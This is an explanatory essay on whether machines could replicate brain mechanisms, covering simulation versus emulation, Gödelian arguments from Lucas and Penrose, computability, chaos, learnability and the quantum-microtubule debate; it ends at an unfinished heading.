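# Can machines replicate the mechanisms of the brain? Technical objections and the wish to keep humans unique

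## What it means to replicate a brain mechanism

Replicating a brain mechanism means reproducing in a machine either what a part of the brain does, such as storing a memory or detecting motion, or how it does it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for attempting this. Neuroscientists want to understand how circuits of cells give rise to perception and memory. Clinicians would like copies to test treatments on, and others hope that AI systems with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. Many people, however, believe that no machine could ever reproduce what the brain does. Some of them argue from mathematics, physics or neuroscience, and critics suspect that some of them are defending human uniqueness.

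"Replication" can mean several things, and an argument that one of them is impossible may not apply to the others. Telling these meanings apart takes a little neuroscience and some philosophy.

### Neurons, signals and maps

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on. According to Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?*, the human brain contains about 86 billion of them. Branching fibres called dendrites pick up most of the incoming signals, and a longer fibre called the axon carries the output away.

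Incoming signals change the electric charge inside the neuron. If the change reaches a threshold, a brief electrical pulse travels down the axon. Neuroscientists call this pulse an action potential, or spike.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike makes the first neuron release neurotransmitters, molecules that act on receptors in the receiving cell and open channels for charged particles. Signalling in the brain is therefore chemical as well as electrical. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and learning depends on these changes.

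Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that alter how neurons behave. They can make a silent neuron fire steadily or in bursts, as *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes. *Women in Neuroscience* (2022) recounts the neuroscientist Eve Marder's work on a small circuit that controls stomach muscles in crustaceans. She found that the same circuit changed its activity under different neuromodulators, which overturned the common belief that a circuit's wiring fixes its output.

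A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Researchers published the first one, for a worm with about 300 neurons, nearly forty years ago. In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) consider such maps necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. A connectome shows one brain at one moment, and it leaves out, among other things, which neuromodulators are active. Marder's research on crustaceans shows why that omission could matter.

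Philosophers of science have largely settled on a minimal definition of "mechanism", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) sets out. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for that phenomenon. In a brain mechanism, those parts are in the brain. What belongs to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon it is a mechanism for. The upkeep of a neuron's membrane belongs to the mechanism that keeps the cell alive, but whether it also belongs to the mechanism of memory is a question for evidence. People who disagree about machines often disagree about questions like this. Nobody can say whether a machine could replicate "the brain" without first naming the phenomenon to be replicated.

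### Simulation, emulation and physical substitute

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A *simulation* gives the same outputs as the original system, given the same starting conditions and inputs, but need not reproduce the internal causes. An *emulation* produces those outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail.

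Their illustration is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

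Modellers choose different levels of detail. One may treat each cell as a point neuron, which adds up its inputs at a single point and fires above a threshold. Another may track the flow of charged particles through every branch of the cell. The web edition of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* counts a model as a brain emulation only if it covers approximately all the neurons, follows an accurate connectome, includes different cell types, uses at least point neurons and runs at the timescale of spikes. A model can meet these requirements and still predict the animal's brain activity badly, because faithfulness is measured separately. The term "whole brain" has no standard meaning. The full report requires 90% of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

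Simulations and emulations are both models, whereas a *physical substitute* is a device that takes over the mechanism's work. For example, a programmer could simulate a heart by fitting a curve to recorded blood pressures, or emulate one by computing how the muscle contracts, the valves close and the blood flows. A cardiologist would learn far more from the emulation, but neither program pumps blood. A total artificial heart does, although it is made of metals and ceramics rather than muscle.

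In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Johannes Brinz (2026) argues that a duplicate must have the measurable properties that a scientific model of the original specifies, and that the causal processes in the model must drive it. Performing the same function is not enough. Brinz uses the example of a forest fire. In a simple model, each square of a grid is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree, and at every step a burning tree sets fire to its neighbours and then vanishes. A laptop can run this model, but nothing burns, because its memory only stores charges that stand for trees. Students could also act out the model by lighting and removing candles on a chessboard. The candles burn, but the students' hands spread the fire. If the students instead use matches that stand close enough to light one another, heat spreads the fire as it does in a forest, so only this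 version is a duplicate.

On this account, one thing duplicates another only relative to some model. An artificial heart duplicates a heart relative to a model of fluid flow. A heart printed from human cells duplicates one relative to a model of anatomy, even though it cannot do a heart's work. If a detailed model of the brain includes ion channels and dopamine, a duplicate relative to that model would need ion transport and dopamine. Certain analog chips, however, might duplicate a small, very simplified network.

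Brinz would call even a detailed brain model on a digital computer a mere simulation, but Zanichelli and colleagues would call it an emulation if it met their criteria. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since both could accept that the program's equations describe the brain's dynamics while the hardware behaves quite differently from a brain.

How much the difference between an emulation and a substitute matters depends on the effect the brain mechanism produces. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds. If detecting motion is like adding, a program with a camera can do that too, and the emulation is nearly a substitute. But no program can release a hormone into the bloodstream without hardware that holds the hormone. Consciousness is a harder case because people disagree about whether it is more like adding or more like releasing a hormone.

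### Three things a machine might match

Someone who objects that machines cannot replicate the brain may mean its *abilities*, such as recognising a face, playing chess or planning a journey. They may also mean its *way of working*, the internal processes behind those abilities. Or they may mean *consciousness*, the fact that there is something it is like to taste chocolate or scrape a knee.

A machine can match the brain's abilities without working the way the brain does, because there is often more than one way to do something. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an article on If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, uses chess as an example. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, found its winning moves very differently from the way he found his. Aeroplanes, similarly, fly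 without flapping their wings. An objector who argues that machines cannot do what brains do because they work differently needs a further premise, that only the brain's way of working could produce the ability, or could produce it with feasible resources. That premise may be true of some abilities, but it needs its own evidence.

Conversely, Deep Blue's victory did not reveal how Kasparov thinks, and a chatbot's ability to write a good condolence letter does not settle whether it feels anything. *If Anyone Builds It* sets consciousness aside in its argument about danger, arguing that a machine that can predict and steer the world is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. That is reasonable for a warning, but someone who hopes to survive as a computer emulation has to care about all three targets.

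### Levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any system that processes information, such as one that sorts a list of numbers, has three levels of description: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical implementation of that procedure.

A computer can sort the list 4, 2, 3, 1 in different ways. With *bubble sort*, it compares neighbouring numbers and swaps any pair in the wrong order. The first pass turns the list into 2, 3, 1, 4, the second into 2, 1, 3, 4, and the third into 1, 2, 3, 4. With *merge sort*, it splits the list into 4, 2 and 3, 1, sorts each half, and then merges 2, 4 with 1, 3 into 1, 2, 3, 4 by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. The two programs are identical at the level of the problem, because they turn any given list into the same sorted list, but they differ at the level of procedure. The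 implementation can also vary while the procedure stays the same, since either procedure can run on any ordinary computer or be carried out by a clerk moving slips of paper around a desk.

The levels help clarify the three targets. Matching an ability means solving the same problem. Reproducing the brain's way of working means at least following the same procedure, and a strict critic will also require the same physical processes. For consciousness, people dispute which level matters. According to *computational functionalism*, carrying out the right computation is enough for a mind, or for consciousness. But "the right computation" might mean producing the right output for every input or following the right procedure. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that defenders of the view have meant different things by it.

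### Sorting objections by level and force

Campero and three colleagues classify objections to consciousness in digital AI systems by Marr's levels and by force, meaning how much each objection would rule out if it were correct. Of the fourteen objections they take from the literature, five challenge only computational functionalism, three point to practical difficulties, and six would make digital consciousness strictly impossible if sound. The researchers disagree about which objections succeed, and they offer the scheme to clarify the arguments rather than settle them.

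The grading shows how little some famous objections would establish. Someone can reject computational functionalism and still expect conscious digital machines, if the hardware happens to have whatever else consciousness requires. Someone else can accept that the mind is a computation but deny that any digital machine could be conscious, because they think the computation has to be analog, using continuously varying quantities instead of ones and zeros. The scheme also shows that some labels cover several arguments. "Enactivism", roughly the view that mind arises from a living body's interactions with its surroundings, covers objections at all three of Marr's levels.

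To apply the scheme to brain mechanisms in general, one has to state the target as well as the level and the force, because the target may be memory or motion detection instead of consciousness. One also has to state the kind of machine. Campero and colleagues deal only with digital systems, and they note that an argument that analog processing is necessary would not rule out *neuromorphic* hardware, chips whose design borrows from neurons and synapses.

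| Force of the objection | Applied to digital consciousness | Applied to any brain mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Against computational functionalism only | Consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital system might have that too | Running the right computation is not enough, but a device with the right physical properties might produce the effect |
| Practical difficulty | Realising the right structure in a digital system is very hard | Nothing forbids the replication, but its cost or complexity puts it out of reach |
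| Strict impossibility | No digital system could realise the right structure | No machine of the stated kind could produce the effect, whatever its resources |

The artificial heart is a useful check on the top row. Pumping is not a computation, so "computation is not enough" is true of hearts, but surgeons still implant artificial ones.

### In principle and in practice

The two lower rows of the table separate what is possible in principle from what is feasible in practice, which people often confuse when they argue about the brain. The amount of work a task takes can depend heavily on the procedure used. To sort a million numbers, bubble sort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while merge sort needs about 20 million. Some procedures scale so badly that a computer running them would not finish within the age of the universe, even though they would provably finish eventually.

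The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks philosophers of mind have paid too much attention to what is possible in principle. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) calls a system's functioning *practically medium independent* if some formal description of it meets two conditions: engineers could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, and the description accounts for everything the system can observably do. A desktop computer meets both conditions, but Chirimuuta argues that the brain probably does not. Today's artificial neural networks are feasible to implement, but they leave out the brain's chemistry and so capture only some of its capacities. A description that included every relevant molecule might account for all of them, but it would not be feasible to run.

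Chirimuuta rightly presents this as an objection of the middle grade. It supplies the premise missing from the argument about ways of working, namely that other routes to the brain's full range of capacities require too many resources. Its strength depends on how much of the chemistry those capacities need, which Chirimuuta acknowledges neuroscientists have not settled. Chirimuuta also deliberately sets aside future breakthroughs in power generation or computing machinery, so this judgement about feasibility, unlike a mathematical proof, could become outdated.

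### Technical and motivated objections

Chirimuuta's argument is a *technical objection*, meaning that it names a feature of the brain or a limit of machines and gives a reason why this would prevent a machine from replicating the brain's mechanisms. A technical objection can be wrong, but it must be possible to find out whether it is. "A machine is only a machine" does not qualify because it leaves nothing to investigate.

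A *motivated objection* is one that a person holds at least partly because they welcome its conclusion. It too may be correct. An objection can be both technical and motivated, because "technical" describes the argument and "motivated" describes why somebody believes it. A neuroscientist might have sound evidence that memory depends on chemical processes no existing chip can reproduce, and might also find the prospect of a thinking machine distasteful. The distaste is a reason for colleagues to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't change how memory works. An entrepreneur who sells AI, or a person who hopes to live on as an emulation, has an obvious motive to find the same evidence unconvincing.

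## Arguments from mathematics that no computer could do it

Several critics of machine intelligence have looked to mathematics for a proof that computers will never match the brain, because better engineering can overturn an objection about feasibility but not a theorem. The theorems they use are sound, but their opponents dispute the premises that connect those theorems to human beings.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

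A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements.

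Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a statement G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists. That would amount to proving G false, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

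The philosopher J.R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. He reasoned as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic follows a definite set of rules, so its output corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it has a statement G that the machine can never produce as true.
3. A human being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
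4. The human can therefore do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the human mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with a new statement that it cannot prove. This is still true if the engineer programs the machine to keep adding such statements forever. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must specify one machine and stick to it, and Lucas then finds a statement that it cannot prove.

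Turing (1950) had already answered an argument of this kind, using a related theorem of his own. Someone describes a machine to a computer and asks whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. For certain descriptions, the computer will either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that someone who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas answered this last point well by noting that he only has to show that each proposed machine differs from a mind in some respect, however trivial. But he still has to show that the mind lacks the limitation. The philosopher C.H. Whiteley illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert (discussed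 in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*).

### Can we know that our own reasoning is consistent?

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the system can prove that conditional statement too. A human outdoes the machine only by knowing that the machine's system is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there is wide consensus that Gödelian arguments against machines fail, and the standard reason, dating back to Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that people cannot always tell whether a system is consistent.

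Even great logicians can misjudge whether a formal system is consistent. In 1932 Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that Church's own system might escape the incompleteness results, but Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser later proved it inconsistent. A formal system that captured everything a human brain can work out would be far harder to assess. As Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967, a person may be a computer but be unable to find out which one.

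Lucas foresaw the objection. People do contradict themselves, he says, but they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. He also thinks we must assume our own consistency in order to think. Neither reply shows that we are consistent, as his argument requires. An inconsistency could go undetected for a long time, as one did in early set theory, an example Lucas raises. And if we can only assume that we are consistent, we do not *know* that G is true.

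The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and the later one, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains a subtler version. Penrose supposes that a formal system F captures all his mathematical reasoning. He trusts that reasoning, so on this supposition F must be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. He then adds the statement "I am F" to form a larger system, F′. On the same supposition F′ is sound too, so he can see that its Gödel statement is true. F′ cannot prove that statement, yet it was supposed to contain everything he could work out by supposing that he is F. Penrose concludes that he is not F, whatever F may be. This version does not require him to inspect F and find it consistent.

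Chalmers takes the argument seriously, but traces the contradiction to the premise that I know my own reasoning is sound. One example involves a reasoner who is certain of never believing a contradiction, and a statement H: "This reasoner does not believe H."

- If the reasoner believed H, the reasoner would also notice believing it, and so would believe a contradiction.
- The reasoner can work this out and, being certain of having no contradictory beliefs, concludes "I do not believe H".
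- But that conclusion is H. The reasoner now believes H after all, and has fallen into contradiction.

This derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a computer, so certainty about one's own soundness causes problems even for a mind that no formal system could capture.

Penrose (1996) replied that the certainty need only cover statements that a particular computation will never finish. H is not such a statement, so the paradox does not arise. He describes an imaginary, non-computational reasoner that judges all such statements correctly and can trust itself without contradiction. This shows that Penrose's premise is coherent but gives little reason to think it is true of humans. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, noted that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879 and that nobody exposed its error until 1890.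 Penrose distinguishes correctable slips like this one from truths that mathematicians find "unassailable", but the distinction supports his argument only if someone can show that mathematicians are never wrong about the unassailable ones. Without that, there is little reason to follow Penrose in looking for a non-computable process in the brain's quantum physics.

In 1951 Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human could ever solve. He believed the first, but recognised that his theorems did not establish it.

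The logician Sergei Artemov (2026) attacks the argument in *Provability of Consistency*, claiming that arithmetic can verify its own consistency. Gödel's formula for consistency states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. In Peano Arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers, "no number" also covers "non-standard" numbers that satisfy the axioms but lie beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. These encode no real proofs. Artemov gives a procedure that takes any ordinary number and constructs a proof, within Peano Arithmetic, that this number does not encode a contradiction. A single further proof in the same system establishes that the procedure always works. He concludes that this demolishes the Lucas-Penrose argument. It would weaken the claim that a machine can never prove its own consistency, but Artemov accepts that Gödel's formula remains unprovable, so Lucas could still point to that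 formula. The older objection is simpler and does not depend on how one defines consistency.

### What the new machine mathematics shows

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found the counterexample using Anthropic's language model Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. According to the conjecture, such a map is reversible as a whole if it is reversible near every point, in a sense made precise by a quantity called the Jacobian determinant.

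The counterexample is a map in three dimensions whose Jacobian determinant is always −2, but which sends three different points to the same place. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, says that checking this is extremely quick. He thinks a brute-force search for the map would have been very unlikely to succeed, because a general polynomial map of that degree would have to satisfy about 1,300 equations with only 120 adjustable coefficients in each polynomial. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result with a proof-checking program. They note that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question.

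This does not refute Lucas. He granted in 1961 that machines might outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and claimed only that each machine would be unable to prove its own Gödel statement. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by a finite calculation, so it is not a statement of that kind. A consistent machine cannot prove its own Gödel statement, however many other problems it solves.

The result does count against a looser belief that people often take from the argument, that mathematical discovery needs insight that computation cannot supply. The picture of a machine that deduces theorems without error also looks dated, because a language model proposes ideas, some of them wrong, and a person or another program checks them. Chalmers objected in 1995 that Penrose treated all computers as systems of axioms and rules, although neural networks do not naturally break down that way. For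 any computer, one can still define a formal system that matches its output, but if the output contains errors, that system may be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem places no limit on it.

### Is everything physical computable?

Other objectors look for something non-computable in the brain's physical activity rather than in its mathematical ability. Defenders of machines sometimes reply, incorrectly, that Turing proved a computer can simulate anything.

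A Turing machine is an abstract computer that manipulates symbols on a tape according to finitely many instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains the Church-Turing thesis as the view that such machines capture the informal notion of an algorithm. According to the thesis, a Turing machine could calculate anything a clerk could calculate by following a definite method. The thesis does not cover the behavior of physical systems such as waterfalls and neurons.

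Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011) separates two claims about physical systems. The *modest* thesis is that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The *bold* thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any physical system, whether or not that system computes. Piccinini defends only the modest thesis. Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses* adds a "super-bold" thesis, which extends to long-run questions such as whether a system will ever settle into a repeating cycle.

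Simulating a brain does not require the super-bold thesis to be true. In an idealised world, colliding billiard balls could form a Turing machine, and no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will eventually stop. But *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* points out that the state of such a system at any given time is computable. Somebody who wants to emulate a brain for an hour only needs to calculate what it does in that hour, not what it would do if it ran forever.

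A digital emulation needs the bold thesis to hold for brains, at least for the aspects of their behaviour that matter, and that is a hypothesis about physics. The original thesis does not show that the mind is a computer. Piccinini (2007) examines the mistake of thinking it does at length in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*.

The best-known threat to the bold thesis comes from Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data*. The wave equation describes, among other things, how sound spreads through air. They found a starting wave whose height a computer can calculate at every point to any desired precision, but which evolves into a wave that no computer can calculate in this way. Campero and colleagues cite this work as one reason to think a brain might do something no digital computer can.

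The result depends on how the accuracy of a calculated wave is measured. Pour-El and Richards also showed that computable starting waves always lead to computable ones if accuracy is measured by the wave's energy, according to *non-computable waves*, a message on a mailing list for logicians. This energy depends on how steeply the wave rises and falls and how fast it changes over time, so a computer given the starting wave to this standard of accuracy also has its slopes. The equation for the spread of heat does not have this problem. Exploiting the effect would require infinitely precise measurements, according to another message with the same title.

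Brains are also made of charged particles rather than ideal waves. On the same mailing list, Vaughan Pratt (2008), in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relatesto Physics*, points to a 1983 proof by John Baez that the quantum behaviour of any number of particles interacting through electric forces is computable. Computing it may still take too much time or memory to be practical. But an objector who appeals to the wave equation has to identify a process in the brain that depends on such peculiar starting conditions, and the theorem about that equation does not identify one.

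### Chaos and the logistic map

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith offer an objection closer to biology. As Campero and colleagues summarise it, consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, whereas engineers design digital computers to suppress chaos. Computers can also, at best, approximate the equations that describe such systems. Small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, so even a tiny approximation error will eventually make a prediction wrong.

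The logistic map is a simple example. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.2, the next value is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64. The table compares this run with one that starts from 0.201.

| Step | Starting from 0.200 | Starting from 0.201 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| 9 | 0.962 | 0.449 |
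| 10 | 0.148 | 0.989 |

After ten steps, one run is near the bottom of the range and the other is near the top. Yet almost every starting value leads to the same long-run pattern. About 20% of the values fall below 0.1, another 20% lie above 0.9, and only about 13% lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One exception is 0.75, which never changes. A copy of the map that started with a small error would soon diverge from the original sequence but keep these proportions.

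A replica of a brain probably would not need to reproduce the exact sequence. If brains are chaotic, even a slightly warmer room will change the course of a brain's activity, but its owner will still remember her childhood and recognise her friends. Turing made a similar point about the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would print for π, but it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart.

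Matching the statistics is not enough either. A random-number generator could reproduce the proportions above without following the rule that 0.64 comes after 0.2. A recording of the first run would match that run perfectly but couldn't show what happens from a start at 0.201. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) say that a system implements a computation only if its transitions are right across the full range of inputs and disturbances, not just along one run. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's rule of change accurately enough that its errors are no worse than the disturbances a living brain tolerates.

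Landgrebe and Smith can reply that nobody knows the rule for a brain coupled to a body and a changing world, and that it may be too complicated to write down. This objection is better than the one about growing errors, but it concerns what scientists can discover rather than what computers can compute. It is also weaker against an implant or a robot, because the real world supplies the environment without any need to simulate it. Computers suppress chaos in their circuits, not in the programs they run, and ordinary digital arithmetic produced the table. A computer that stores finitely many digits must eventually repeat itself, unlike a truly chaotic run, but storing more digits can postpone the repetition.

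Being unpredictable also doesn't make a system impossible to simulate. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Stephen Wolfram (1985) argues that one can always calculate a physical system's behaviour step by step, even when there is no shortcut to the answer.

### Learning a mind from data

Some objectors accept that the mind is computable but argue that the computation is intractable, meaning that the time or memory it needs grows explosively. Campero and colleagues describe one version, in which running a conscious process on digital hardware would take more than exponential time. Since the brain runs such processes in real time, anyone who holds this view needs a reason to think that the brain's physics makes it enormously faster than digital hardware.

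A different version concerns how engineers might obtain a human-like system. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues allow that cognition may be a form of computation, but argue that nobody could feasibly produce it by machine learning. They imagine an engineer who has ideal data and may use any learning method. She can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She must find a program of limited size that behaves appropriately more often than random choice would, by a non-negligible margin.

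The proof shows that any method that could always do this in a feasible time could also solve an *NP-hard* problem. Nobody has found an efficient method for any such problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The conclusion looks devastating because the method would only have to do slightly better than chance.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied later that year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows only that no method can efficiently learn from every possible pattern of situations and behaviours. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and may be much easier to learn than the worst case. Similarly, no one knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor every 600-digit number, but a 1 followed by 599 zeros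 is easy to factor. Guerzhoy says that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for each learning method's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands, though it does not show that learning a human mind is easy. Language models already respond appropriately to written prompts far more often than chance. This is a problem for van Rooij and colleagues unless the rest of human behaviour is far harder to learn than the part people write down.

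### What each argument would forbid

If Lucas were right, no rule-following machine could match all of human mathematical ability, so no digital emulation of a mathematician's brain could be complete. He would not have ruled out an artificial memory or a working visual implant, since he expected machines to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour. He also accepted that someone might build a system so complex that it could answer Gödel's question. He wrote that there would then be "two ways of bringing new minds into the world", though he would refuse to call the new system a machine. Penrose's version also allows for an artificial device that uses whatever non-computable physics the brain uses.

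If the brain relies on a non-computable process, no digital computer could exactly emulate the mechanisms that depend on it, but a physical device that used the same process might still replace them. The argument from chaos would rule out predicting one brain's precise future. It would also rule out replication only if the ability in question, or consciousness, depended on that precise course of events or on a coupling that no model can capture.

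If the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues did apply to human behaviour, it would rule out one approach, which is training a system on examples of what people do. It would not apply to an emulation that engineers built from measurements of a brain's cells and connections, because they would be copying the mechanism instead of inferring it from behaviour.

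## Arguments from physics: quantum effects, electric fields, continuous signals and energy

Penrose's argument from Gödel led him to look for a process in the brain that no computer could reproduce, and he thought quantum physics might supply one. Other critics, without relying on Gödel, also think computers cannot replicate the brain because of how it physically works. They point to the electric fields around neurons, signals that vary continuously, or how little energy the brain uses.

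### Quantum computing inside neurons

Quantum physics allows a particle to be in a *superposition* of several states, such as two positions at once. While the superposition is *coherent*, its parts can interfere with one another like overlapping waves, and quantum computers use this interference. Contact with the surroundings destroys coherence, a process called *decoherence*. Engineers often must keep quantum devices extremely cold to delay it.

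In the 1990s Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that neurons contain natural quantum computers. Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), places these computers in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape. According to the theory, many tubulin molecules enter a superposition of two shapes. On Penrose's view, each shape bends spacetime slightly differently, which makes the superposition unstable, so it collapses by itself after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy needed to separate the two arrangements of matter. The theory holds that each collapse is a moment of experience and influences the neuron in a way no algorithm could.

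More tubulins mean a larger E and a quicker collapse. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński calculate that a superposition of a billion tubulins would last about half a second. Twenty billion would collapse in 25 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of the 40-per-second brain rhythm that the theory originally linked to consciousness. But the superposition has to stay coherent inside a warm, wet cell until it collapses.

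Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. In the superposition, each of these ions would be in two places about 10 nanometres apart, one on each side of the membrane. A water molecule bouncing off any one of them would reveal which side the ion is on and end the superposition. With a million ions exposed, this would take about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even if a neuron could fire by moving a single ion, the superposition would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

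Tegmark considered a kink of electric charge travelling along a microtubule in a superposition of two positions. He estimated that the superposition would last 10⁻¹³ seconds, while the kink would take millions of times longer to cross even a short microtubule. He concluded that there was nothing fundamentally wrong with simulating the brain using neural networks that obey classical physics.

Hagan and his co-authors, who include one of the theory's founders, agree that superpositions of firing and non-firing neurons are unlikely, but they say Tegmark analysed the wrong microtubule model. He modelled travelling kinks, whereas Orch OR involves tubulin shapes. In Tegmark's formula, a superposition's survival time is inversely proportional to the distance between its superposed positions. He used a distance of at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, but Orch OR requires atomic nuclei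 to separate only by about their own width, which is some ten million times less. That change alone would lengthen the survival time to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. Further corrections for tubulin's distribution of charge and for the surrounding material bring it to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds.

| Superposition | Estimated survival | Time the process takes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ s | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ s for a spike |
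| Charge kink in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ s | 5 × 10⁻⁷ s to cross a short tube |
| Tubulin shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ s | 2.5 × 10⁻² s to collapse |
| Tubulin shapes with shielding (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ s | 2.5 × 10⁻² s to collapse |

The corrected time is still at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds needed for a collapse. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suppose that the cell's energy supply keeps the water around microtubules ordered and that a gel of another protein, actin, adds protection. Tegmark had already doubted that the water outside a microtubule, which fills the whole cell, could be part of an isolated quantum system.

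Hagan and his co-authors also object that Tegmark's formula predicts that coherence lasts longer as temperature rises, the opposite of what physicists observe. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later paper, attributes this objection to a mistake about the temperature range in which the formula applies.

According to Ma and Wang (2026) in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, the theory's proponents have since 2014 also allowed collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds, involving about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Slower "beats" between slightly different microtubule vibrations are supposed to produce the familiar brain rhythms. Earlier collapses make decoherence less of a problem, but when proponents can choose the timescale so freely, the theory is harder to test by calculating decoherence times.

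Some quantum theories of mind do not need long-lived coherence. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark's article of the same title, defends a theory in which decoherence helps to explain how thoughts affect the brain. Tegmark's numbers do not count against this theory, but the theory also does not treat the brain as a quantum computer.

### Experiments on microtubules

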